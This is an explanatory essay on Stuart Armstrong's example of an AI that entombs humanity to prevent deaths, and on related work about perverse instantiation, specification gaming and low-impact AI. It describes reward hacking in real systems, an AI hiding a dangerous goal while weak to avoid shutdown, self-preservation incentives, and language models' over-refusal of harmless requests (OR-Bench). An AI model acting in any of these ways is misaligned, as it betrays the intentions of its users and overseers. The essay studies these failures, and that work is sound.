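# The AI that keeps humans safe by entombing them: Stuart Armstrong's example of a literal goal

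## Armstrong's example and the argument it makes

Stuart Armstrong's tomb example is a thought experiment about a very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) whose programmers have given it a rule against killing people. The AI follows the rule, but it also shuts every human being in concrete bunkers 10 kilometres underground, alive and on feeding drips, because that is the most reliable way to prevent deaths. It has done what its programmers wrote, without malfunction or malice, but none of them would have accepted the result.

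Armstrong described the scenario on 8 March 2014 in an interview for The Next Web, *Artificial Intelligence could kill us all* (2014), which is the source for the details given here. A mathematician by training, he was then a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University centre that studied threats to human survival. He had just published *Smarter Than Us* (2014), a 51-page book on the same subject for general readers. In it, he asked whether people can instruct machines cleverer than themselves to steer the future as people would like, and which goals to program into them. The book was commissioned by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, according to MIRI's February 2014 announcement, *New eBook*. A passage quoted on Goodreads' *Smarter Than Us Quotes* gives the book's thesis that human-level AI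 is plausible and could become extremely powerful, that programming it safely means solving many problems in ethics and mathematics, and that present expertise falls far short of that.

### From an email filter to the tombs

Armstrong began the interview's argument with an anti-virus program that screens incoming email and aims to stop as many viruses as possible. As ordinary software, it can do little except delete messages. If it became superintelligent and able to act in the world, one way to stop every virus would be to kill everyone and shut down every computer, since nobody could then send email. The program would need no hostility toward people to do this. Armstrong called this "sort of a silly example", but he used it to make a broader claim that the death of all humans would score well under a great many goals.

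Five months later, in *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines*, Armstrong (2014) gave a similar example about a very powerful spam filter. He wrote that it might have the spammers killed, shut down the entire internet, or have everyone everywhere killed. He argued that most possible goals become dangerous once the AI pursuing them is powerful enough.

The interviewer from The Next Web suggested adding a specific rule, "Don't kill humans". Armstrong replied that such a rule is harder to write than it looks, because a programmer would have to define what a human is and what life and death are. Even if someone managed this, he said, the AI's goal would then be to entomb every human being under the Earth's crust, "because any other action would result in a less ideal outcome".

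That last clause matters more than the entombment. An AI that merely obeyed a rule against killing could leave people where they are. Armstrong's AI ranks every possible action by how well it serves the rule and takes the top one, so it treats a limit on its own conduct as a quantity to maximise. The interviewer's question didn't call for that change, and Armstrong made it without comment. A sceptic may fairly ask why a prohibition should behave like a goal at all.

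Retellings mostly avoid the difficulty because they start from a different instruction. In June 2015 Armstrong spoke at a London debate organised by the research firm Gartner, and TimesLIVE's *Machines will take over and destroy us* (2015) reported that an order to keep humans "safe and happy" could end with everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. HotHardware's *Oxford Professor Says Future AI Could Enslave Humans* repeated this version, crediting The Telegraph. An order to keep people safe already states a goal, and it leads more easily to the tombs. The phrase "keep humans safe" does appear in the 2014 interview, but in a different passage, where Armstrong said that a computer copy of a human mind would not misread it.

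Adding "happy" to the instruction was presumably meant to rule out a miserable life underground, but the AI meets the new requirement by replacing the feeding drips with heroin drips and leaves the coffin as it was. In a companion example Armstrong gave at the same debate, also reported in TimesLIVE, an AI ordered to prevent human suffering kills all humans, because the dead do not suffer. The two instructions lead to opposite results, yet both sound like things a kind person might say, so the example does not depend on one unlucky choice of words.

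TimesLIVE attributed the danger to the nuances of human language, which a computer could easily misinterpret. Armstrong gave a stronger diagnosis in his 2014 interview. He assumed that the programmers had defined their terms successfully, and argued that the AI would still entomb people even though it had understood its instructions correctly.

### Objectives, maximizers and proxies

An AI's *objective* is the quantity or condition that people have built it or told it to bring about. For the email program, this is the smallest possible number of viruses delivered. A *maximizer* is a system that picks whichever available action scores highest on its objective, however small the gain. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) recounts the best-known imaginary example, which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2003. A superintelligent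 robot has the goal of manufacturing paper clips, and it ends up turning the whole world into a paper clip factory. Unlike the owner of a real paper clip firm, who stops when the orders run out, the robot never has a reason to stop, because one more clip always raises its score.

The *literal specification* is the objective as someone wrote it down or measured it, rather than as they intended it. People seldom notice the gap between the two, because other people usually close it for them. *Value is Complex and Fragile*, an online essay, gives an everyday example in which this didn't happen. A man in Oxford asked his virtual assistant, a woman working in India, to find him a bicycle he could buy that day. She sent him bicycles for sale all over the world. He asked for local ones, and most of those on her next list were expensive. He asked for inexpensive ones and got children's bicycles. When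 he specified an adult's bicycle, she sent him a list of adult bicycles in need of repair. Every list met the request as he had worded it. He could correct his request each time and lose only a few minutes, whereas people whom an AI had sealed in bunkers could not correct theirs.

Armstrong attributed the same gap to what an order leaves unsaid. In his essay on intelligent machines, he wrote that people who hear "filter out the spam" also hear an unspoken "and don't kill everyone in the world". An AI might not share that background, so its programmers would have to spell out every unstated limit. He thought even the limit on killing everyone was surprisingly hard to state precisely.

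A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for something people care about. For example, the algorithms that select what social media users see typically have the objective of maximizing clickthrough or something close to it, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Clickthrough is how often users click on what they see, which is easier to measure than how much good the material does them. Armstrong used happiness to show what a powerful AI could do with a proxy. If the AI measures happiness by surveys, an efficient method is to publicly execute anyone who reports being unhappy. If it measures happiness by a chemical marker in the brain, it can forcibly inject everyone with the chemical. Either method raises measured happiness without making people happier in any sense they would recognise.

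In the tomb example, survival is the proxy and safety is what people care about. Survival is ordinarily a reasonable measure, because a hospital or car maker that keeps more people alive has nearly always left them better off too. But an agent with options that no hospital has can keep people alive without keeping them safe.

### The argument as four premises

Armstrong's reply to the interviewer is only a few sentences long. Written out as an argument, it needs four premises:

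1. The AI is powerful enough to confine the whole of humanity, and nobody is able to stop it.
2. The AI is a maximizer.
3. Its objective counts survival and omits the rest of a good life, such as freedom, company and work worth doing.
4. Of all the actions open to the AI, confinement scores highest on survival.

If all four hold, the AI confines everyone. The reasoning is valid, and a critic has to attack a premise.

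Suppose, to use invented figures, that under the AI's protection a person living an ordinary life has a 99.990 per cent chance of surviving the year, and a person in a bunker has a 99.991 per cent chance. Over eight billion people, the bunkers would save about 80,000 lives a year. A human official would weigh those lives against everyone's liberty and would not build the bunkers. The maximizer's objective does not include liberty, so it would build them even if they saved only one life.

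Armstrong spent much of the interview on the power that premise 1 assumes. He told The Next Web that because an AI is software, someone could copy a human-level AI a hundred times, train the copies in a hundred professions, and then copy each of those a hundred times, producing ten thousand high-level employees in perhaps a week. His essay added other routes to power, including playing the stock market, running economies until people depend on the AI completely, and hacking most of the world's computers. He also expected an AI with a dangerous goal to hide it while still weak, because it could not achieve the goal if people switched it off. Without premise 1, the example would describe an ordinary software fault, since a weak system with the same objective would give absurdly timid safety advice and somebody would correct it.

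Premise 2 gets much less support. Armstrong stipulated that his email program "wants to achieve the highest success" and carried the assumption over to the AI with the rule against killing. A system that accepted a good enough survival rate would never go as far as entombing people. The next section covers AI systems that have maximized their scores in ways their designers did not foresee, and Bostrom's term for outcomes like the tombs, "perverse instantiation". One objection to both premises 2 and 3 is that an AI clever enough to build the bunkers would surely know that nobody wanted them. The section on whether a capable AI would read the instruction so literally discusses this objection.

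The obvious way to avoid premise 3 is to put more than survival into the objective, and Armstrong's own remedy was of this kind. He told The Next Web that people need to program in what a good life for humans is, or else what the AI may and may not interfere with, in a form that a computer can use. He did not think this would be easy. In a line from his book quoted on Goodreads, he wrote that "it seems we need to solve nearly all of moral philosophy" to program a safe AI. That may overstate the difficulty even on his own terms, because a list of things an AI must leave alone could be much shorter than a theory of the good life. The section on the meaning of "safe" tests several definitions of the word, along with premises 3 and 4.

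Premise 4 is probably false if read literally. Rock 10 kilometres down is hotter than boiling water in most places, and people who lie still on drips for years lose muscle and bone and get infections. An AI trying to keep people alive might prefer to put them in padded flats with exercise machines. But the argument still works without the bunkers, as long as some arrangement that people would hate scores higher on survival than every arrangement they would accept. This is easy to believe, because many things people enjoy, such as driving and swimming, carry a small risk of death.

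### A forerunner in fiction

The idea is older than AI research. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", published in the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* in 1947, Underhill sells household robots in a town that fills up with far better machines, the humanoids. Their governing rule is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They take over the work, forbid pastimes in which somebody might get hurt, and operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy about it. Their inventor tries to undo what he has made but fails, and they operate on him too. Underhill, afraid of the same treatment, assures them that he is perfectly happy, and sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do. The confinement is gentler than in Armstrong's example, since people keep their houses and the daylight, but the surgery serves the same purpose as the heroin drip. Because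 the humanoids have a duty to guard people from harm, the story also avoids the one feature that makes the 2014 version awkward to defend, which is the need to explain how a mere ban on killing grew into such a duty.

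## Perverse instantiation and specification gaming

The eighth chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, the same year as Armstrong's interview, introduces a term for outcomes like the tombs. *Perverse instantiation* occurs when an AI satisfies the criteria of its final goal in a way that "violates the intentions of the programmers who defined the goal". Wolf-Brenner's *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions* quotes this wording from the book's second edition. A final goal is one that the AI pursues for its own sake. Armstrong's tombs fit the definition, with preventing deaths as the final goal.

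### From smiles to electrodes

Bostrom develops the idea through a series of goals. Programmers first tell a superintelligent AI to make us smile, expecting it to tell jokes or improve people's lives. The AI instead paralyses human facial muscles into "constant beaming smiles", a phrase that *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) quotes from Bostrom. The programmers then add a rule against interfering directly with facial muscles. According to a commentary on the chapter by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the AI responds by stimulating the part of the brain that controls those muscles. When the goal becomes "make us happy", the AI implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains and leaves them switched on.

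The rule about facial muscles fails because it blocks one route to a high score without changing what the AI is scored on. Asking for happiness works better, since people wanted smiles mainly as a sign of happiness. But the AI still needs some criterion for happiness, and if that criterion is intensity of pleasure, electrodes will score higher than jokes. Armstrong's coffins with heroin drips are much the same outcome.

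*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's book reprinted on a university website, describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is to make one person, its project's sponsor, happy. While the AI is weak, it can do this only by giving helpful answers, showing a pleasant personality and earning money. Its performance improves as it becomes more capable, until it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. The AI's goal stays the same throughout, but its growing capability gives it more ways to pursue that goal.

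*Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* attributes these failures partly to crude definitions. A person with a paralysed smile would be unlikely to pass a broader psychological test of well-being that also covered relationships and meaning. But the paper also gives a case that a better definition does not fix. An AI told to "make all people flourish" could kill everyone, because with no people left, nobody fails to flourish.

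Wolf-Brenner objects that Bostrom's definition depends on the vague word "intention". People use AI because it finds solutions they have not thought of. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that astonished spectators and its own designers. They had not intended the move, but nobody would call it perverse. Wolf-Brenner suggests separating what is unintended from what is merely unanticipated, which seems to fix the definition. AlphaGo's move was only unanticipated, since its designers were glad of it once they saw it. The bunkers would be unintended, because the AI's programmers would reject the plan as soon as they understood it, whether or not they had thought of it beforehand.

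### Infrastructure profusion and wireheading

Bostrom uses the term *infrastructure profusion* for cases where an AI turns a large part of the accessible universe into equipment for pursuing its goal. One of his examples is an AI asked to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was unproved when he wrote. The AI converts the solar system into computing material to work on the problem. IEET treats this as a special form of perverse instantiation, but the harm arises differently. The mathematicians would welcome the answer and object only to what the AI consumed in getting it. With the tombs, people object to the state of affairs that satisfies the goal, and they would object just as much if the bunkers took no resources to build.

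*Wireheading* means seizing the reward signal. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) contrasts two AIs. One has the goal of maximizing the number of smiling humans and fills the solar system with microscopic pictures of them. The other hacks itself and sets its reward variable to the maximum. If Armstrong's AI were like the second, it would overwrite the number in its memory that recorded how many people were alive, and it would not need bunkers. Such an AI could still endanger people, since according to the same paper it might do best by making sure it survived for a long time or by running many copies of itself. The AI in Bostrom's electrode example alters people's brains and leaves its own reward signal intact, so it is not wireheading. The two are easy to confuse because the term comes from stories about people who stimulate their own brains.

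### Are the tombs a "malignant" failure?

Bostrom's *malignant failure modes* include perverse instantiation, infrastructure profusion and "mind crime", in which an AI mistreats conscious beings it simulates. *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group on the book, defines a malignant failure as one that involves human extinction. Entombed people are alive, so Armstrong's example seems not to meet this definition.

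The definition is too narrow, however, because it would exclude Bostrom's own leading example, in which the people with paralysed faces are also still alive. The EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* has a better definition, a failure that results in an existential catastrophe. Bostrom uses "existential catastrophe" for the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as well as for extinction. In a 2003 passage quoted in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), he had already described such a loss, a "false utopia" in which people might for a time approve of how things stand although "things essential to human flourishing have been irreversibly lost". The tombs meet this description, except that hardly anyone would approve of them even for a time. They also allow no second try, which *Superintelligence 12* lists as a feature of malignant failures.

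The definition of existential catastrophe affects how permanent the loss must be. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks among other things whether to define it by loss of potential or by loss of expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the AI breaks down and the survivors dig themselves out. A strict reader might deny that humanity has lost its potential, because a good future is still possible. But the expected value of humanity's future has fallen almost to nothing, and that seems the more sensible thing to care about.

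The entombment may eventually fit even the extinction reading. An AI that tries to minimize deaths has a reason to prevent births, because everyone who is born eventually dies. If no more children were born, humanity would go extinct when the last entombed person died.

### Why a maximizer goes to extremes

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained one reason in a talk at Google, transcribed as MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. He used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. In his version, the broom is a program whose objective is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Extra buckets earn nothing once the cauldron is full, but the program can never be certain that it is. It therefore chooses the action with the highest *expected* score, which here is the probability that the cauldron is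 full. Even if that probability is 99.9 per cent, a broom with time to spare may raise it slightly by adding another bucket, because the cauldron might have a leak or "full" might require water slightly above the brim. Mickey would have given a flooded workshop a large negative score, but he left it out of the objective, so the flood doesn't lower the broom's score.

An AI with the goal of keeping everybody alive is in the same position, because there is always some unlikely death left to prevent.

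One remedy is to let the AI stop at "good enough", for example once it is 95 per cent sure of success. According to IEET, Bostrom replies that nothing guarantees the AI will reach 95 per cent by a method people would find sensible. This qualifies the earlier claim that a system content with a good enough survival rate would never entomb anyone. Such a system doesn't need the bunkers, but they also meet its threshold, so something else in its design has to make it choose a milder plan. IEET's commentator was unsure how seriously to take such possibilities. Bostrom's reply shows that a threshold is an incomplete safeguard, but it gives no reason to expect the extreme plan.

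The other reason concerns what an objective leaves out. In a remark that MIRI quotes, Stuart Russell observed that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns this into a theorem. In the paper's model, a person values every attribute in a list that describes the state of the world, but gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them. The theorem assumes that resources are limited, that more of any attribute uses more resources, and that each attribute has a lowest possible value. If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute that the objective omits will be at its minimum.

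Suppose the robot's objective includes only human survival, and it has settled on a state that leaves people a little liberty. Reducing that liberty slightly would free some resources, which the robot could spend on survival. That would raise its score, so the state it settled on was not its best.

Driving an attribute to its minimum is not always disastrous, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need further assumptions to guarantee disaster. Roughly, they assume that a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low. Under these conditions, optimizing the incomplete objective eventually leaves the person arbitrarily badly off.

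Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, finds these conditions both too weak and too strong. He imagines a world whose total value is happiness plus beauty, neither of which can fall below zero, and a proxy that measures only happiness. The resource limit is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, where *x* is happiness and *y* is beauty. Maximizing the proxy removes all beauty and raises happiness to about 4.25. This lowers the total value from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 of each, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if the world started with 2 of each. The conditions also exclude any scale of value with a lower limit, although an outcome on such a scale can surely still be terrible.

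Neth's replacement condition is easier to apply to the tombs. Optimizing a proxy leaves people worse off than they are now if the proxy omits some feature that is above its minimum today, and every possible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. People now have some liberty, so anyone who thinks no gain in survival could make up for losing all of it must conclude that optimizing a proxy that omits liberty would leave people worse off.

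The model contains no uncertainty, and it describes where the optimization ends but not how soon. It also assumes that reducing any attribute left out of the robot's goal frees something the robot can use. This is plausible for the liberty to drive or swim, but less so for company. Isolation is bad for people's health, so an AI maximizing survival might well let its prisoners talk to each other.

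Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person can keep benefiting from a robot by revising its objective at regular intervals. This works only if the robot does not waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and leaves them able to revise its objective, which Armstrong's AI does not.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an AI must choose one of three arrangements for everybody, and its objective is to maximize the chance that a person survives the next 50 years. The figures are invented.

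| Arrangement | Risk of death per year | Chance of surviving 50 years | Liberty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | 0.8% | 0.67 | 1 |
| Curfew | 0.4% | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Bunker | 0.01% | 0.995 | 0 |

Each survival figure is the yearly chance of survival raised to the 50th power. For ordinary life this is 0.992^50, or about 0.67, which is lower than the figure for the bunker, so the bunker is the better option if only survival counts.

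Now the programmers add liberty to the objective, multiplied by a weight *w*. Ordinary life scores 0.67 + *w*, the curfew scores 0.82 + 0.5*w*, and the bunker still scores 0.995. Ordinary life scores highest when *w* is above about 0.33, and the bunker scores highest below that. The curfew never scores highest. Programmers who set *w* at 0.32 when they needed 0.33 would therefore get the bunker rather than a slightly overcautious AI.

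Setting the weight correctly doesn't help if the AI cannot observe liberty directly. Suppose the programmers measure liberty by the absence of complaints, so that a population with no complaints scores 1. The AI can then sedate the people in the bunker so that nobody complains, which scores 0.995 + *w*. Ordinary life scores at most 0.67 + *w*, even if nobody complains, so the sedated bunker scores higher for every positive *w*. The programmers included the missing value but, as with smiles, measured it by a sign that the AI could produce without it.

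### Specification gaming in real systems

All these examples are imaginary, and most assume a superintelligence, but *specification gaming* also occurs in existing AI systems. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". By April 2020 they had collected about 60 examples, mostly from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. When the specification is a training reward or a test score, researchers usually call the behaviour *reward hacking*.

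Researchers who wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. In another case, a program learning a boat-racing game received rewards for hitting green blocks along the course, so it drove in circles hitting the same ones and never finished the race. A third system, trained on human judgments of whether a simulated hand had grasped an object, learned to hover the hand between the object and the camera, where it only appeared to be grasping. Like the sedated bunker, this behavior scored well on the evidence people were using.

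These failures are much milder than Bostrom's. The Lego arm didn't do what its designers wanted, but it did nothing they would dread. Like the tombs, these cases involve a faulty objective and a system good enough at optimizing to find the fault. Krakovna and colleagues add that a better learning algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss, so mistakes in the specification matter more as algorithms improve. This is some evidence for Armstrong's argument that a capable system could satisfy a literal goal in a way nobody wanted, but not that the result would be as extreme as entombment. A later section discusses whether a system that understands what people meant would still do this.

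### Avoiding failure by stopping the activity

Two real cases resemble the tombs more closely, because in each a system avoids a bad result by giving up the activity that could lead to it. The older is a program for playing Nintendo games, which the computer scientist Tom Murphy described on 1 April 2013 in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*. The paper was partly a joke, but the program was real. It had no built-in definition of winning. Murphy played a game for a short while, and the program looked for numbers in the console's memory that tended to rise as he played. It treated increases in those numbers as progress and searched for button presses that would raise them further.

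This worked well enough on *Super Mario Bros.* but badly on Tetris, where the player fits falling pieces together and loses when the pile reaches the top of the screen. The program stacked its pieces poorly. Just before the last piece would have ended the game, it pressed pause and never resumed, so the game could not be lost. Murphy had not given the program a safety goal, and it looked only a short way ahead, so the comparison with Armstrong's AI is loose. But pausing the game, like putting people in bunkers, preserves a score by stopping the activity that the score was about.

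The newer case is that of language models, which developers train to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for instructions on making a weapon. If the safety score is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, a model that refuses everything scores 100 per cent. *Over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, is a partial form of this behaviour. In a typical example, a model refuses to tell a programmer how to kill a process (stop a running program) because of the word "kill".

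Justin Cui and colleagues' *OR-Bench* (2025) tests how often models refuse harmless requests. It uses 80,000 prompts that look harmful but are not, spread over ten categories of request that models commonly refuse. About 1,000 of these form a harder subset. The test also includes 600 harmful prompts, so that a model cannot do well by answering everything. Across 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. The rank correlation was nearly 0.9, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

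The tested models were mostly from 2023 and 2024, so the figure does not show how often current models refuse. The tested models also did not refuse everything, whereas a system that only maximized the safety score would. Their developers also trained them to be helpful, which works like the liberty term in the invented example. Scoring a model on harmless prompts as well as harmful ones corrects the test in the same way. This correction has the same weakness, because a test that counts only refusals will score a vague answer as helpful.

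## Why it is hard to say what "safe" means

Counting refusals is one way to define safety for a language model, but an AI in charge of protecting people would need a much broader definition. A quick way to test any proposed definition is to ask whether it would count the tombs in Armstrong's example as safe. Some definitions fail this test. Others pass but also rule out harmless things, or depend on a choice that somebody still has to make.

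### Survival and freedom from distress

The simplest definition of "safe" is that everyone stays alive. Armstrong built his example around this definition, and the entombed humans meet it. It also gives the wrong answer in ordinary hospitals, where a dying patient's decision to refuse a ventilator would count as a failure of safety.

If safety also requires that nobody is injured or in distress, the AI can keep everyone in the bunkers sedated. This definition rules out dentistry, exams and most love affairs, because they can hurt or upset people. If the goal is pleasure instead, the AI can implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains, as in Bostrom's example.

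### A ban on killing

Another approach is to forbid the AI itself from harming anyone, instead of describing how people should fare. The narrowest version is "Don't kill humans", the rule that The Next Web's interviewer proposed to Armstrong.

A *constraint* limits what the system itself may do. As a constraint, a rule against killing forbids every action that kills someone, and the AI chooses among the remaining actions by some other objective. Armstrong's AI instead treats the rule as the objective "minimize deaths". It must also count deaths from every cause, because an AI that minimized only its own killings could get to zero by switching itself off.

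Some rules also cover inaction, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional "zeroth law", which forbids a robot to harm humanity or, by inaction, to allow humanity to come to harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) points out that it is unclear whether the inaction clause means causing harm by inaction or merely failing to help. If failing to help counts, an AI that lets people drive their own cars breaks the zeroth law, and Armstrong's argument applies again.

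A ban on killing would not forbid the bunkers either. If the AI had some other reason to confine people, such as keeping them away from its off switch, the ban would allow this as long as the confinement killed nobody.

Almost every action carries some risk of death, since a delivery van may hit a pedestrian and a useful medicine may kill one patient in a million. If the ban covers any chance of killing, the AI can do nothing useful. Even inaction may violate the ban. Muehlhauser and Helm note in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) that a rule never to harm people cannot be followed when every available option, including inaction, harms someone. The programmers therefore have to choose a probability of killing below which the AI may act.

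The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) that using a probability threshold creates problems. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. Shooting him is permissible if he means to kill them and absolutely forbidden if he is innocent. If the threshold is 95 per cent certainty of guilt, and there are two such skiers, each 96 per cent likely to be guilty, the rule permits shooting either one. But the chance that both are guilty is only about 92 per cent, so the rule seems to forbid shooting both.

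An AI would face this problem constantly. Suppose a rule allows it to take any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. The rule would allow each of a thousand deliveries if each carried half that risk. But together the deliveries would carry a risk of about one in 2,000, so the rule would forbid them if the AI treated them as a single plan.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008) that such constraints protect individuals, so the threshold should apply to each possible victim separately. This removes the contradiction, but an AI may act on a far larger scale than a man with a rifle. If it exposed each of eight billion people to a risk of death just under one in a million, it would follow the rule, yet the expected number of deaths would be nearly 8,000.

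### Harm compared with a baseline

Shutting people underground surely harms them even if nobody dies, so a ban on harm ought to forbid the tombs. It needs a definition of harm, however. According to Richens and colleagues, the most widely accepted one is that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They turn this into a formula:

*h*(*a*, *y*) = the average over *y′* of max{0, *U*(*ā*, *y′*) − *U*(*a*, *y*)}

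Here *a* is the action the AI took and *y* is the outcome. The default action, *ā*, is what the AI would otherwise have done, and *y′* is an outcome that might have followed *ā*. *U* is the person's utility, which measures how well off she is by her own preferences. The average weights each *y′* by its probability, given what actually happened. Because of the maximum with zero, only cases in which the default would have been better for her count as harm.

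The formula can distinguish between treatments with the same survival rate. Suppose half the people with some disease die without treatment. A mild treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A risky treatment cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both have an 80 per cent survival rate. Compared with no treatment, the mild one does no harm, but the risky one has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the patients it kills would have recovered without it. Richens and colleagues propose that an AI should maximize utility minus *λ* times harm, where *λ* measures how averse the AI is to causing harm.

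Whether the tombs count as harm depends on *U* and *ā*, which someone has to choose. Suppose *U* counts only survival, as in the medical example, and the default is to leave people alone. Then confinement doesn't harm people who would have lived anyway, and it benefits those who would have died outside. It harms only those who die in the bunker but would have lived outside. With the previous section's invented figures, a 0.995 chance of surviving 50 years in the bunker and 0.67 outside, the expected harm is at most 0.005 per person. The AI would still prefer the bunkers to leaving people alone unless *λ* was at least 65.

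If *U* gives liberty enough value, confinement harms nearly everyone compared with leaving them alone. But whether an act counts as harm also depends on the default it is compared with. In one of the paper's examples, Alice does not harm Bob by declining to give him a set of golf clubs. If she is a shop clerk and he has already paid for them, she does harm him, because the default is now that she hands them over. Similarly, somebody might take full protection as the default for an AI whose job is to protect people. If *U* counts only survival, such an AI would harm everyone who went outdoors and had a fatal accident. And if people are already in the bunkers and the default is to carry on as before, keeping them there for another day harms nobody, however much they value liberty.

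Richens and colleagues accept that no single default suits every case, and they regard the need to choose one as an advantage of their definition. That is reasonable for a doctor comparing a drug with a placebo, but it helps less with an AI that reshapes everybody's life at once, because people could disagree about what would have happened otherwise and what the AI owes them. A rival definition by Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern uses a default level of utility instead, which somebody still has to choose.

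### An AI that changes little

Three years after his interview, Armstrong published a proposal that avoids defining harm. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) gives the AI the objective *u* − *μR*. Here *u* is the AI's score on its task, such as making paper clips. *R* is an *impact measure*, a penalty on how far the AI changes the world, and *μ* sets the weight of that penalty. The task score has an upper limit so that it cannot outweigh the penalty for a huge impact.

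*R* is defined by comparing the world with the AI running to the world as it would be if the AI had never been turned on. One version uses millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Nobody needs to care about these facts. The hope is that a powerful AI could not remake the world without disturbing some of them. Moving everyone underground would disturb the stock exchange, so this definition forbids the tombs even if the programmers never thought of liberty.

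An AI designed to have little impact would also avoid large effects that people want. If people asked it to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth, it would not do so, because saving the planet is a very large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest giving the job to two AIs, each of which calculates one coordinate and considers only cases in which the other AI is switched off. In those cases the laser misses, so each AI can supply its coordinate without expecting any impact, and together they hit the asteroid. This method requires people to know exactly which large effect they want.

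For other tasks, the programmers could start with a high *μ* and lower it until the AI did something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that there may be no safe setting, because the AI could go from doing nothing to doing something dangerous in a single step. Six years later, Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, still called a formal definition of low impact "elusive".

Much of the difficulty lies in choosing the *baseline*, the state with which the AI compares the world. The obvious choice is the world as it was when the AI started. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant. A program earned a reward for reaching a square, while a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry person who would eat it. The program could reach its square just as quickly without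 touching the sushi. But eating the sushi would have been an irreversible change from the starting state, so with that state as the baseline, two of the three impact measures led the program to take the dish off the belt, which the researchers call *interference*.

Some versions of the penalty counted only irreversible changes. Death is irreversible, and so is much of what people do every day, so an AI with such a penalty would again have a reason to interfere by storing people in bunkers, from which it could in principle release them later.

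Krakovna and colleagues avoided interference by using a baseline in which the program does nothing, but this could lead the program to undo its own work. They rewarded a program for saving a vase that was about to fall off a belt. Under most versions of the penalty, it saved the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the program had done nothing. A medical AI with the same fault might cure a dying patient and then kill her. Comparing each state with what would have happened if the program had skipped only its latest action prevented both the interference and the undoing in these tests.

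Two years later, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), by much the same team (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues), described a case that this version misses. A program opens a door to go to a shop, and the wind will break a vase if the door stays open. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the program does nothing, so the program has no reason to close the door. The paper therefore returns to a baseline that starts at the beginning of the task. Its method rewards the program for keeping future tasks possible, but only those that would also have been possible under the baseline. The paper proves that this removes the incentive to interfere when every action has a predictable result.

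The proof assumes that the baseline is already given, and Krakovna and colleagues leave open how to choose it. "Doing nothing" is not always a suitable baseline. In the 2018 paper's example, an AI is driving a car along a winding road, and doing nothing would cause a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car would not count as a side effect.

### Consent and the good life

Hardly anyone would agree to live in a bunker, so a rule that people must consent forbids the bunkers, provided the AI cannot influence their answers. An AI able to build the bunkers could probably trick or drug people into agreeing. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that an AI with the goal of satisfying human desires might rewire people to desire nothing except lying on the ground. People rewired this way would gladly consent to the bunkers. Rewiring them could be easier than building a utopia, because desires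 conflict between people and often within one person.

The programmers would therefore have to define free and informed consent, and decide whose consent counts, given that babies cannot consent to anything. If everyone has a veto, the AI can hardly put up a street light, but if a majority is enough, it can entomb the minority.

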